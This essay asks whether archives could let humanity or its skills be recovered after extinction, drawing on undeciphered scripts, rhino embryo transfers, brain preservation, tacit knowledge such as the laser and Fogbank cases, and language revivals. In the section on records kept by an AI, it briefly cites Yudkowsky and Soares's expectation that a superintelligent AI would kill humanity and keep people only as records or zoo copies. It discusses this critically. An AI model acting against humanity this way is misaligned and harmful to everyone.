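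Linear A, an older script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can roughly sound out many of its words. They are fairly sure that *ku-ro* means "total", because the numbers after it are the sums of the entries above them. But the words did not clearly match those of any known language, and there was much less text to work with. In the 70 years after Ventris's success, nobody produced a decipherment that specialists generally accepted.

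The most important difference was that people had never stopped speaking and writing Greek. Durability was not the difference, because tablets in both scripts survived for more than 3,000 years. Jean-François Champollion had similar help with Egyptian hieroglyphs. Besides having the Rosetta Stone, with its Greek translation, he knew Coptic, a descendant of ancient Egyptian that Christians in Egypt still used in worship.

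Archives that rely on parallel translations may not help a reader who knows none of the languages. The Long Now Foundation has engraved more than a thousand translations of Genesis on its Rosetta disks. Anyone who can read one of them can use it to help decipher the others, but a species that evolved after we died out would be unable to read any of them at first.

A good lunar archive would still be easier to understand than Linear A in one respect, because it would hold far more text, along with films of people talking while they cook, argue and point at things. Clever finders might learn a language from the films if they could first work out how to play them.

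Whoever finds the records might also understand the message and do nothing. Scientific American describes the hundreds of stones on Japan's northeastern coast that record past tsunamis, some from 600 years ago. One warns people not to build any lower on the hillside. The inscriptions are in the readers' own language and concern their own safety, yet people mostly ignored them, and the tsunami of 2011 killed more than 18,000. Bringing humanity back would be far harder than heeding those warnings, and we would be asking strangers to do it mainly for our benefit.

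### Eggs, wombs and parents

A genome also needs a cell that can use it. In animals, the first is the egg cell, which holds the machinery that copies DNA and makes proteins from it. A mammal embryo then needs a womb, and a young mammal needs somebody to feed it and show it how to live.

A human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, but Turchin and Denkenberger say it is unknown whether sequence data would be enough to recreate a person. They would also store dried blood and frozen embryos, though they have little hope that the embryos would remain viable. After 100 million years, the embryos would probably be useful only as information about how to build new ones, which is a problem for anyone who takes the historical view of species and relies on embryos to continue the human lineage.

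The northern white rhinoceros shows how hard reproduction can be even when most of the parts are available. Only two animals remain, Najin and her daughter Fatu, and neither can carry a calf. The BioRescue consortium collects eggs from Fatu, fertilizes them in a laboratory in Italy and transfers the embryos to female southern white rhinos, which are close relatives.

Embryo transfer has produced a rhino pregnancy once, with a southern white rhino embryo in 2023. The surrogate, Curra, died before genetic tests confirmed that the male fetus had come from the transferred embryo, according to Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo*. BioRescue then began using northern white rhino embryos. Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *BioRescue scientists produced three new embryos* (2025) lists transfers in July 2024, December 2024 and May 2025, none of which led to a lasting pregnancy.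 After the December transfer, the team saw changes in the surrogate's uterus, but the tests were inconclusive.

Three more transfers failed in the second half of 2025. By April 2026 the team had made 39 pure northern white embryos but still had no lasting pregnancy, according to Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026). The team has since brought in two more surrogates that have already borne calves. In September 2026, Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left* (2026) reported no later result and said that all recently collected eggs had come from Fatu, who is 26.

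Six failures don't rule out the method. If each transfer had a 10% chance of success, all six would fail about 53% of the time. With a 40% chance, all six would fail only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower than 40%. Ol Pejeta Conservancy points out that IVF in humans took more than 100 attempts.

The programme also has advantages that the finders of a lunar archive would lack. It has fresh eggs, a closely related species to carry the embryos, and vets who have treated rhinos for years. A calf born soon could grow up with Najin and Fatu, while one born after their deaths would never meet a northern white rhino from an earlier generation. The finders of our archive would need a substitute for a human womb, unless some living species could carry a human baby. They would probably have better technology than BioRescue, but they would be starting from a description of an animal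 none of them had ever seen.

The beings that brought humanity back would then have to raise the first children, who would grow up with no human adults. These beings would have learned about childhood from recordings. Recordings played over a loudspeaker were not enough on their own for the zoo-bred honeyeaters, but a very capable teacher might do much better, especially if it could answer the children and correct them. The children would have a hard time recognizing their teachers' mistakes.

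### Preserved and scanned brains

A preserved brain might avoid some of these difficulties. It could hold an adult's memories, language and character, so whoever revived that person would not have to bring up a child. A brain also contains things its owner never wrote down, including tacit knowledge, so it is probably the closest thing to a complete record of a person.

There are two ways to try to bring a person back from a preserved brain. One is to repair the brain and restore it to life. The other is to scan it in enough detail to capture the connections between its neurons, then run a computer model of it, called an emulation. The stored scan is a file that doesn't think or remember, but a working emulation would do what the brain did, so it might be a mind. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

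A scan needs representation information as well. With only a complete map of a brain's wiring, the finders would not know how strongly each connection worked or how it changed with experience. They would need a more detailed scan or a theory for inferring the rest. The map might be like a tablet in Linear A, where scholars know what many signs sound like but can't understand the sentences.

Researchers who favour brain preservation have surveyed other experts about it. The median neuroscientist gave a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. These are opinions about something nobody has done, and people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually interested in the idea. But the figures are too high to dismiss preserved brains as science fiction. Both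 figures are estimates of what is possible. Reviving an actual patient would also require good preservation, perhaps centuries of reliable storage, and someone willing to carry out the revival.

Storage for 100 million years is a harder problem. By Turchin and Denkenberger's figures, chemical reactions are about 700 trillion times slower at liquid nitrogen temperature than at body temperature. A brain kept that cold for 100 million years would undergo about as much chemical change as a warm one does in five seconds. Some permanently shadowed lunar craters are colder still. But cold does not slow radioactive decay, and all tissue contains a little radioactive potassium. The paper suggests that the connections between neurons might outlast DNA because they are larger, but nobody has tested this over anything like the time required.

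Brain preservation has one ethical advantage over stored DNA, because the person can say beforehand whether they want to be revived. Nobody can ask a child whom strangers might grow from a genome file whether they want to be created, so a request in the archive to bring humans back would express our wishes, not the child's.

It is less clear how far preserved brains would preserve humanity. Reviving one chemist would bring back one person and that person's knowledge. Thousands of revived people could form a community, but if they were all emulations, there would still be no living *Homo sapiens*. On the psychological view that Sauchelli describes, emulations might still count as us. If so, running enough of them would come much closer to bringing humanity back than any library could.

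### Records kept by an AI

If AI systems outlived us, finding and reading the archive might no longer be the main difficulties. An AI trained on human writing would already be able to read our languages, and it could copy the files before they decayed. If it had a 90% chance of completing each of the first four steps in the table, it would have about a 66% chance of reaching the last one. If there were then a 1% chance that its goals included reviving us, the total would be about 0.7%, so the AI's goals would be by far the largest obstacle.

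Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether an AI would preserve us out of historical interest in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly expect a superintelligent AI to kill us, and think it very unlikely to care about preserving its own history. Even if it did, it might keep our brains "in amber" or store a file describing how our atoms were arranged, so its interest in history would not obviously give it a reason to let anybody live.

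Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch what they call the most plausible story in which humans go on living after such an AI. The AI keeps records of us and sends probes to other stars. Some probes meet aliens, who buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares joke that the humans in this alien zoo could debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died". They leave that question open, but they don't consider the outcome a happy one.

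Everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe would have lost the life they had, and whether a copy made later would be the same person is at best disputed. The copies would exist because somebody found them useful or entertaining, and their owners could pause, alter or delete them. They would have even less control over their lives than zoo animals, which can't be edited.

Turchin is more hopeful. In a forum discussion of *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity’s data on the Moon*, someone asked whether we would want a civilization with quite different values to revive us. He replied that evolution would probably have given the finders values fairly similar to ours. He allowed that even human values can be unpleasant, and gave zoos as an example, but he still thinks being alive is better than being dead, except in the case of infinite torture.

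His point about evolution does not carry over to an AI, which would not have evolved as we did. Many people share his preference for life over death, and somebody who arranges to have their brain preserved may reasonably take the gamble. But a person can be glad to be alive in a zoo without thinking that humanity has survived there. If self-direction is part of what we want to preserve, the finders would have to run the copies or raise the children and also set them free.

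## Skills that written records do not pass on

Even a willing reader who understands every word of an archive may be unable to do what it describes. Reading every book about the violin doesn't make someone able to play it. The backup argument works only if later readers can recover our skills as well as our texts, which depends on how much of a skill a text records and how much a reader can work out without a teacher.

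### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it more fully as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

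The words in brackets make a large difference to an archive. If nobody has written something down, the builders can go and ask. If nobody could write it down, asking won't help. The sociologist Harry Collins separates three cases in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realize that it matters.
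- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. A cyclist balances without being able to say how, and a page of physics would not keep a beginner upright.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in one. Riding a bicycle through heavy traffic takes a sense of what other road users expect, which varies from city to city.

According to Taber, who reviewed the book, Collins thinks individuals are parasites on collective knowledge, which is located in society much as thought is located in a whole brain rather than in single neurons. This seems overstated, since a few survivors of a community would carry much of its knowledge with them. But one person living alone could not keep that knowledge up to date, because nobody could correct them.

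A thorough archive could capture most relational knowledge. Readers could acquire somatic knowledge by practising, provided their bodies were enough like ours. Collective knowledge would be the hardest to recover after extinction, because the community that taught it would be gone.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

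In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 main transfers of know-how he traced involved somebody moving for a long stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

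In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today), Collins explains one reason why people failed to build a working laser from a circuit diagram alone. The diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but it doesn't show that the wire has to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. People who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work.

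One extra sentence in the article would have solved this problem, but at first nobody knew which sentence to add. The builders did not fully understand their own lasers, and one told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how his worked. They also passed on requirements that turned out not to matter. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which at least one group could not manage. But a British team filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American team used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

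The study makes written records look less useful than they can be. Some of the physicists were competing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for anybody else to do it. A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the first thing one American group did with it was telephone the people who wrote it. Collins also concedes that a new experimental technique is an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. People who built an archive to help strangers succeed would leave out less, but they would still leave out whatever they hadn't noticed.

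Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. A later generation would have the textbooks but would have to repeat something like the original invention.

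Mackenzie and Spinardi draw much of their evidence from history. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also set out to copy the design, and took longer than the original project.

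The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the work went into producing nuclear material in a country that the war had devastated. The British case is harder to explain, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and had presumably brought some of the tacit knowledge home. The Americans may have spread the skill among several thousand staff, so that a few physicists could not bring all of it back. A shortage of money and equipment could also explain the British case.

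MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might still make a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the gradual loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, along with the loss of the institutions and materials that a weapons programme depends on.

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The government stopped making it and dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish warheads, which required more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all of the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished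 warhead was a year late, and the production problems cost $69 million.

GAO puts most of the blame for the Fogbank delay on poor management, although Fogbank has become a popular example of a forgotten technology. The new plant opened about a year behind schedule, which matches the length of the delay, and NNSA ran fewer trials in the pilot facility than it had planned. Only $22 million of the $69 million went on fixing production, and the rest paid for a substitute material and for keeping an assembly plant on standby. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued at the time that the report showed mismanagement, not a lack of expertise. In answers reprinted in the Center's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it ever forgot the recipe. But it admits that losing experienced staff made the work harder, even though it had the most to gain from denying the problem.

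The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, which reported that staff reconstructed the process from historical records and made a purer product than the original. The warheads needed the missing impurity, so the staff had to change the process to put it back. As with the laser's short wire, the records may have been accurate about everything their writers thought important. The retired workers might not have been able to explain the impurity either, but they would have gone on producing it.

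### Skill loss in small populations

A community can also lose a skill while people are still practising it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a model of how this happens. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, but now and then somebody does better, by luck or experiment, and becomes the one whom others copy next. The average skill then changes as follows:

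Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- z is one person's skill, z̄ is the group's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of learning to the next.
- α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β measures how much the learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
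- ε is a constant, about 0.577, which comes from the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich uses for the results of copying.

In a group of N people, the best person is on average β ln N above the group's average. Those who copy that person fall back by α − βε on average. The group improves if the first amount is larger than the second, and gets worse if it is smaller. Setting Δz̄ to zero gives the break-even population:

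N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, the group needs about 620 learners (e^6.423), and about one learner in 1,100 equals or beats the person they copied. If α/β is 9, the group needs about 4,550 learners (e^8.423), and about one in 8,100 equals or beats the person they copied. Large groups can keep difficult skills because they produce enough of these rare successes.

Henrich applies the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He starts with an estimated 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived, leaves out children, allows for men and women doing different work, and is left with 800 to 1,000 people learning any given skill. With 800 learners, a skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving slowly, while one with a ratio of 9 would decline.

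The archaeology fits this pattern reasonably well. Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over time, but bone tools dwindled. At one site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for each bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for each 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. By the time Europeans came, Tasmanians were using about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich assumes that both groups had the same mental abilities, so he explains the difference entirely by how many people could learn from one another.

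However, Henrich acknowledges that nobody had measured α or β for any real tool when he wrote. He can sort skills into simple and complex by looking at them, but it is hard to rule out that he chose the ratios to suit the result.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because the tools weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder. People there wore sewn capes and moccasins, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north. This answers the climate argument well, though a single comparison can't rule out every local reason for dropping a tool. The fishing evidence is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites after about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that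 the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on the fishing evidence.

Later critics objected more broadly that the model connects population with skill only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions don't match the evidence from archaeology and living hunter-gatherers. Defenders replied that the model's population size, N, is the number of people who learn from one another, possibly across many bands, so a census of one group is the wrong test. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups retained complicated skills better. Defining N this way is fair, but it makes the theory harder to check, because nobody can count a prehistoric network of learners.

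The objection about implausible conditions has some merit. Many people learn crafts mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman around. Henrich says that adding this to the model leaves the break-even population unchanged, but his equation for it assumes that copying a parent causes no average loss of skill. If people instead copy their parents as imperfectly as they copy experts, and only half of all learning is from the expert, the ln N term is halved and the break-even population for a ratio of 7 rises from 620 to about 380,000. Small societies have kept up difficult crafts with far fewer people. Parents probably pass on more than this version of the model allows, because the model includes only copying, while parents also teach by watching a child's attempts and correcting them over many years.

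### What records could add

Henrich's model assumes that people learn from living practitioners. If there are none, N is zero and the formula is undefined. The model does not include written records, so we can only guess what they would change.

Good notes might lower α by warning learners about common mistakes. If they cut the ratio of α to β from 9 to 7, a population of 620 could maintain a skill that would otherwise need 4,550. Records can also preserve the best past work, so that one unlucky generation doesn't lower the standard for the next. A well-made old boomerang in a museum partly does this, because it shows learners what to aim for, though not how to achieve it. But a manual that made everybody work the same way would also lower β, and if it halved both α and β, the break-even population would not change.

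These benefits all go to communities that still practise the skill, and they could matter a great deal to small ones. A group of 80 people would meet a zoo's genetic target for a century, but by Henrich's formula it could sustain only skills with a ratio below about 5. The group would need either excellent records or a simpler way of life.

A crop can outlast the knowledge of how to use it. A gene bank could store bitter cassava perfectly, but anyone who ate the root without processing it to remove the cyanide could be poisoned. The anthropologist Virginia Nazarea proposed pairing seed banks with "memory banks", in which researchers would record what farmers know about growing, cooking and choosing each variety. She developed the idea with sweet potato growers in Bukidnon, in the southern Philippines.

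Interviewing farmers is a sensible way to collect relational knowledge, and it would cost little compared with losing a harvest. But a recorded interview, like a frozen seed, does not change, while farmers keep adjusting to new pests and tastes. It also captures only what the farmer thought to mention and the interviewer thought to ask. Nazarea's later work focuses more on gardeners who keep growing old varieties because they are fond of them, which preserves the plant and the know-how together.

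### Skills recovered without a teacher

People have sometimes recovered a lost craft with no living teacher. Don Crabtree, a self-taught stoneworker from Idaho, spent decades learning to reproduce Folsom points, thin spear points with a long groove down each face. Nobody had made them for more than 10,000 years. He worked from the points themselves, without any text.

Crabtree also had human hands and the same kinds of stone, and he could see at once whether a blow had worked. Other stoneworkers have since produced similar grooves by different methods, so a good copy doesn't prove that anyone has found the original technique. This hardly matters if the aim is to have the tool, but it matters more to somebody who wants to continue the tradition.

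People can also recover craft skills from texts. The Making and Knowing Project at Columbia University has reconstructed recipes from an anonymous sixteenth-century French craft manuscript, including instructions for casting small animals in metal. But its researchers have had help from expert makers, who already know how molten metal behaves. The manuscript's author could leave out such knowledge because readers in a sixteenth-century workshop had it too.

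Some of the cases that seem to show the importance of tacit knowledge also include successes. NNSA made Fogbank again, and says the new material is at least as good as the old. Collins notes that two European laboratories built a more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians did. Henrich reports that people in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific, lost the art of making canoes and had begun to recover it by the middle of the nineteenth century, though their new canoes were cruder than the old ones.

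In most of these cases, the people who succeeded already had related skills and only had to fill a gap in their knowledge. They could also tell when they had succeeded, because it is easy to see whether a laser works or a canoe leaks. Readers after human extinction would have the second advantage for many of our tools, but much less often for skills like tact or comic timing, which are judged by how other people respond.

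### Video, sensors and AI tutors

Video would have prevented some of the failures that Collins described. A film of a working laser would have shown the capacitor right next to the electrode, even if nobody in the film mentioned it. Sensors could also record temperatures, forces or traces of impurity that the workers never noticed. Such recordings make relational knowledge much easier to store, because the person making the record no longer has to guess what will matter. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a reader has to pick out the important detail from many unimportant ones.

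AI can help people search old records. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that its weapons researchers use to search more than two million old documents. Most of the people who created these documents no longer work at the laboratory, and the project's manager estimates that a human would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue them. Terrier answers questions by finding the relevant documents, so it is well suited to recovering forgotten information that someone wrote down.

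The same issue of the laboratory's magazine stresses mentoring and the deliberate transfer of lessons that "can't be found in manuals or databases". The laboratory has eight decades of records, a new tool for searching them and strong reasons to avoid another Fogbank, yet it still thinks it needs mentors. That is decent evidence that documents are not enough for this kind of work, although the magazine doesn't measure how much the mentors add.

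An AI tutor could watch a learner's attempts and correct them, unlike a search tool or the loudspeakers that failed to teach the zoo-bred honeyeaters. But a tutor that had only read about the laser would be like the people who "had all the particulars" and had never built one. Collins heard of only two such failures, and a capable AI could know far more particulars than any physicist and compare thousands of failed attempts. It might well notice that only the lasers with short wires worked. If it had a laboratory, it could build the laser itself and then teach from experience. The archive would then have given the AI a head start, and the AI would have reinvented the rest.

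Collective knowledge is a different problem. Taber reports that Collins thought machines could not perform actions that depend on reading a social context. Today's chatbots can often tell, at least in writing, whether a remark is rude or a joke is out of place, and they learned this from text in which people rarely stated the rules. So written records seem to carry more collective knowledge than Collins expected, if the reader can take in enough of them. But a stored model's knowledge of manners would stop when its training ended, and if humans were gone, nobody could correct its mistakes.

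## Languages and rituals kept in archives

Speaking a language takes tacit skill, as building a laser does, but it also takes other people to talk to. Several communities whose languages were no longer spoken have used old documents to start speaking them again. Their efforts are some of the best human evidence on the backup argument, because these communities have tried to recover a living practice from an archive.

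### What a dictionary leaves out

The anthropologist Bernard Perley (2025), in *Documenting the Unexpected*, describes looking over photocopies of a nineteenth-century dictionary of Maliseet, an Algonquian language of eastern Canada, with his mother. She was fluent, so she could confirm some entries and contest others. Without a speaker like her, many of the dictionary's mistakes would go unnoticed.

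Speakers also have to find words for new things. Missionaries who translated the Bible into Diyari, a language of South Australia, used a verb for stabbing with a spear or stone knife to mean writing with a pen. A speaker today might extend it to typing, or might find that ridiculous and borrow the English word. Old documents can show how people extended the language, but not what they would have said next.

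Children change a language too. They say "goed" and "mouses", and adults usually correct them, but some mistakes like these become standard. English speakers once said "holp" where they now say "helped", and "a napron" where they now say "an apron". Adults argue about usage, such as whether "literally" can mean "figuratively", and make jokes by using a word where it doesn't quite belong. An archive could hold thousands of these arguments and jokes, but no one would be adding to them.

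One of Perley's stories describes a use of language that nobody compiling a dictionary would have anticipated. A teacher on a reservation had been teaching children to count in their heritage language. At recess he found a group of boys playing a fast Japanese card game with those numbers, which they used more quickly than he could.

Better planning would fill some of the gaps in language archives. Linguists rarely record adults talking to small children, and their recordings often feature old people remembering the past. Someone who learned a language only from these recordings might be able to tell a long story about a hunt but not know how to interrupt politely or comfort a toddler.

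### Zombie voices

In the essay *Zombie Linguistics* (2012), Perley criticizes the rush to record the last speakers of endangered languages, work that journalists often describe as saving those languages. He calls the recordings "zombie voices", neither dead nor alive, because a machine can play them anywhere without anyone speaking.

Part of his complaint is about resources. At a workshop he attended, the same teacher said a linguist wanted the school to record every event in the language. The school lacked the resources to do that and also teach the children. Perley also dislikes words like "death" and "extinction", because people take extinction to be permanent and may give up on a language they could still bring back. He grants that alarm can also help. At a meeting in his own community, the organizer let everyone read that Maliseet was on the verge of extinction, then asked them to support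 an immersion programme.

This warning about comparing languages with species is fair, but biologists also have trouble with the word "extinct", as the bucardo's frozen cells showed. Many people who work on languages no longer spoken now call them "sleeping", which is close to Novak's idea of a torpid species.

Linguists have defended documentation in several ways. Nash (2013), in *Response and Rejoinder to Perley's 'Zombie Linguistics'*, calls Perley's concerns accurate but suggests that he generalizes from his work on a single language. Thieberger, in *Language and music recordings and the responsible researcher*, argues that archived recordings let other people check a linguist's analysis, down to a single word or sound. Not all documenters claim to save a whole language. Perley quotes one, Nicholas Evans, who admits that linguists capture only a fraction of what any speaker knows.

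The best argument for recording comes from Perley's later essay, in which he celebrates the Maliseet singer Jeremy Dutcher, who built new songs from old wax-cylinder recordings he found in a museum. Those recordings were zombie voices by Perley's definition, but Dutcher could not have made the songs without them. Still, it seems right to put teaching first where elders and children live in the same village. Recording becomes urgent when the only speaker is 90 and nobody is learning.

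### Hebrew

Hebrew was nobody's mother tongue between the second and nineteenth centuries, the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann told Babbel, a language-teaching company. But Jews kept praying, studying and writing in it, and those from different countries sometimes used it to talk to one another. When people began to revive it as a spoken language in the 1880s, they could draw on the Bible, the rabbinic literature and some 1,700 years of later writing, and many men could already read it. Today about nine million people speak it.

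The revivers of Hebrew had to supply many words. In Ezekiel's vision, *hashmal* is something that glows, and Israelis now use the word to mean electricity. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, the best-known reviver, coined a word for "dictionary". His son, born in 1882, is usually called the first native speaker of modern Hebrew.

Scholars disagree about how much of the old Hebrew language came back. Zuckermann (2009), in *Hybridity versus Revivability*, argues that people are unlikely to revive a language without bringing in features of their own mother tongues. He therefore calls the modern language "Israeli" and regards it as a hybrid, both Semitic and Indo-European. *Language Revival and Multiple Causation* contrasts this view with the traditional one, that Israelis speak revived Hebrew, a Semitic language, and the revisionist one, that they speak Yiddish with Hebrew vocabulary, which would make their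 language Indo-European.

There is good evidence that Yiddish influenced modern Hebrew. Israelis greet each other with *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", which follows a Yiddish phrase. Most of them pronounce several pairs of consonants the same way, though ancient speakers distinguished them. But they still build verbs by fitting vowels around a root of consonants, as the writers of the Bible did. Some differences from biblical Hebrew also predate the revival. The rabbis who compiled the Mishnah around the year 200 already used verbs in a way much closer to the modern past, present and future, so comparing modern Hebrew only with the Bible overstates how much the revivers invented.

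One might also object that English took in a huge amount of French after 1066 and is still English. Zuckermann would answer that English had an unbroken chain of native speakers and Hebrew did not. Biologists have much the same disagreement about species, and Zuckermann writes in *A New Vision for Israeli Hebrew* (2006) that a language is "more like a species than an organism". Anyone who requires a continuous line of native speakers will say that Hebrew ended and something else began. But Hebrew had an unbroken line of readers, and it isn't obvious why only native speakers should count.

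Using the name "Hebrew" for both the biblical and the modern language has practical consequences. Zuckermann and Holzman (2014), in *Let my people know!*, say that most Israeli pupils fail to understand the Hebrew Bible, and blame schools for treating it as if it were written in the language the pupils already speak. If they are right, a revived language can make an old text harder to read, because readers don't notice which words have changed meaning.

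### Wampanoag

Wampanoag, or Wôpanâak, is an Algonquian language of south-eastern Massachusetts. When Jessie Little Doe Baird began a project to revive it in 1993, nobody had spoken it since the 1860s, according to Constantine (2026) in *Language Reclamation*. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) reports that she had no elders to record and that no one knew what the language had sounded like.

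The Wampanoag language is unusually well documented. The missionary John Eliot published a complete Bible in it in 1663, with help from Wampanoag translators whom he hardly credited, and later writers compiled vocabularies. Wampanoag people also wrote wills, deeds, letters and petitions, which contain words for kinship and land that the missionaries had little reason to write down.

The documents rarely show which syllable to stress, but the linguist Norvin Richards inferred the stress rules from Eliot's translation of the Psalms. Eliot had put the Psalms into iambic verse so that congregations could sing them, and Richards looked at which syllables fell on the strong beats. The method is ingenious, though it assumes that Eliot, who was English, heard the stress correctly.

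Baird and her colleagues also drew on related languages that people still speak. Perley recounts a film in which Baird says she could not find the word for "dog". She took the Maliseet-Passamaquoddy word, *olomus*, applied the regular sound differences between the two languages, and arrived at *anum*. But Constantine lists *annum*, "dog", from a vocabulary that Josiah Cotton compiled in 1707, so the word was already on record. If Baird worked out *anum* before anyone noticed Cotton's entry, the match confirms her method.

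The project's dictionary now has more than 9,000 words, and Baird's daughter grew up as the first native speaker in over a century. In 2016, GBH's *This Lost Native Language of Massachusetts Is Waking Up Again* counted 15 adult speakers and about 75 children at various levels. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language* later reported more than 100 speakers of varying fluency. Today's speakers use a new spelling system and a partly inferred pronunciation, and nearly all of them learned English first. A Wampanoag speaker from 1700 would probably understand much of what they say but find the accent strange.

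### Myaamia

Myaamia is the language of the Miami people, whose homeland was around Indiana. The US government removed many of them to Kansas and then Oklahoma. The last speakers had died by the early 1960s, according to Baldwin (2026) in *Reflecting on Myaamia Language Revitalization Efforts*, though Baldwin and Olds, in *Tending our garden*, allow for a date as late as the 1970s. The language had no speakers for about 30 years. Families had stopped passing it on well before the last speakers died. One elder remembered that his grandfather spoke Myaamia to the farm animals but refused to teach him, saying life would be too hard if he learned it.

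Daryl Baldwin found some Myaamia word lists among his late grandfather's papers and began teaching his children the language at home in the 1990s. The World's *How the Miami Tribe got its language back* (2016) describes words taped to the family's walls and kitchen counters. When the children slipped into English, their parents asked them in Myaamia, "How is that said?" The parents were often only a little ahead of the children.

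As a graduate student, David Costa uncovered many documents, including dictionaries by French missionaries of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. There were no sound recordings, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How to Resurrect a Lost Language*. Staff now copy each document, type it out, translate the French, work out the grammar and discuss with community members how people might use the words today. Aacimotaatiiyankwi's *From the Archives* (2025) reports that their database held more than 100,000 words and phrases by October 2024.

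The number of Myaamia speakers is harder to establish. Shea, Mosley-Howard and Hirata-Edds, in *A community-driven approach to assessing language and cultural revitalization*, think measuring proficiency is "not currently appropriate", and look instead at whether the work strengthens people's ties to the community. Leonard (2011), in *Challenging "Extinction" through Modern Miami Language Practices*, says the programmes aim for a confident Miami identity and some knowledge of the language, not fluency for everyone. He reported at the time that a few families had begun passing the language on to their children. Baldwin now has grandchildren born since people began speaking it again.

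A community is entitled to choose its own goals, and outsiders who call the Myaamia revival a failure because few people are fluent are judging it by a goal the community didn't set. But the backup argument depends on how much of a language people can recover from documents, and so far they have recovered part of Myaamia.

Leonard says it is also a common view among the Miami that their language will differ from what their ancestors spoke, and that this is fine. They use it in new songs, in games and online, and English affects how they speak it. Leonard objects that linguists call such changes "attrition" in indigenous languages and "change" in large ones, which seems a reasonable complaint.

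### What the revivers already had

All these revivers could already speak, read and bring up children in another language, such as Yiddish or English. They used that language to study the grammar of the one they were reviving and to discuss their work. Those who used Eliot's Bible could also read the Bible in English, so they didn't have to decipher his translation without a known text to compare it with.

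They also wanted the language, usually for reasons that had little to do with its usefulness. Pérez Báez and Spence's *Current perspectives on awakening languages* lists motives such as family cohesion, identity and justice for earlier generations whom governments had forced to give up their languages. These are reasons for a descendant to learn Myaamia, but they would mean little to someone with no connection to the Miami.

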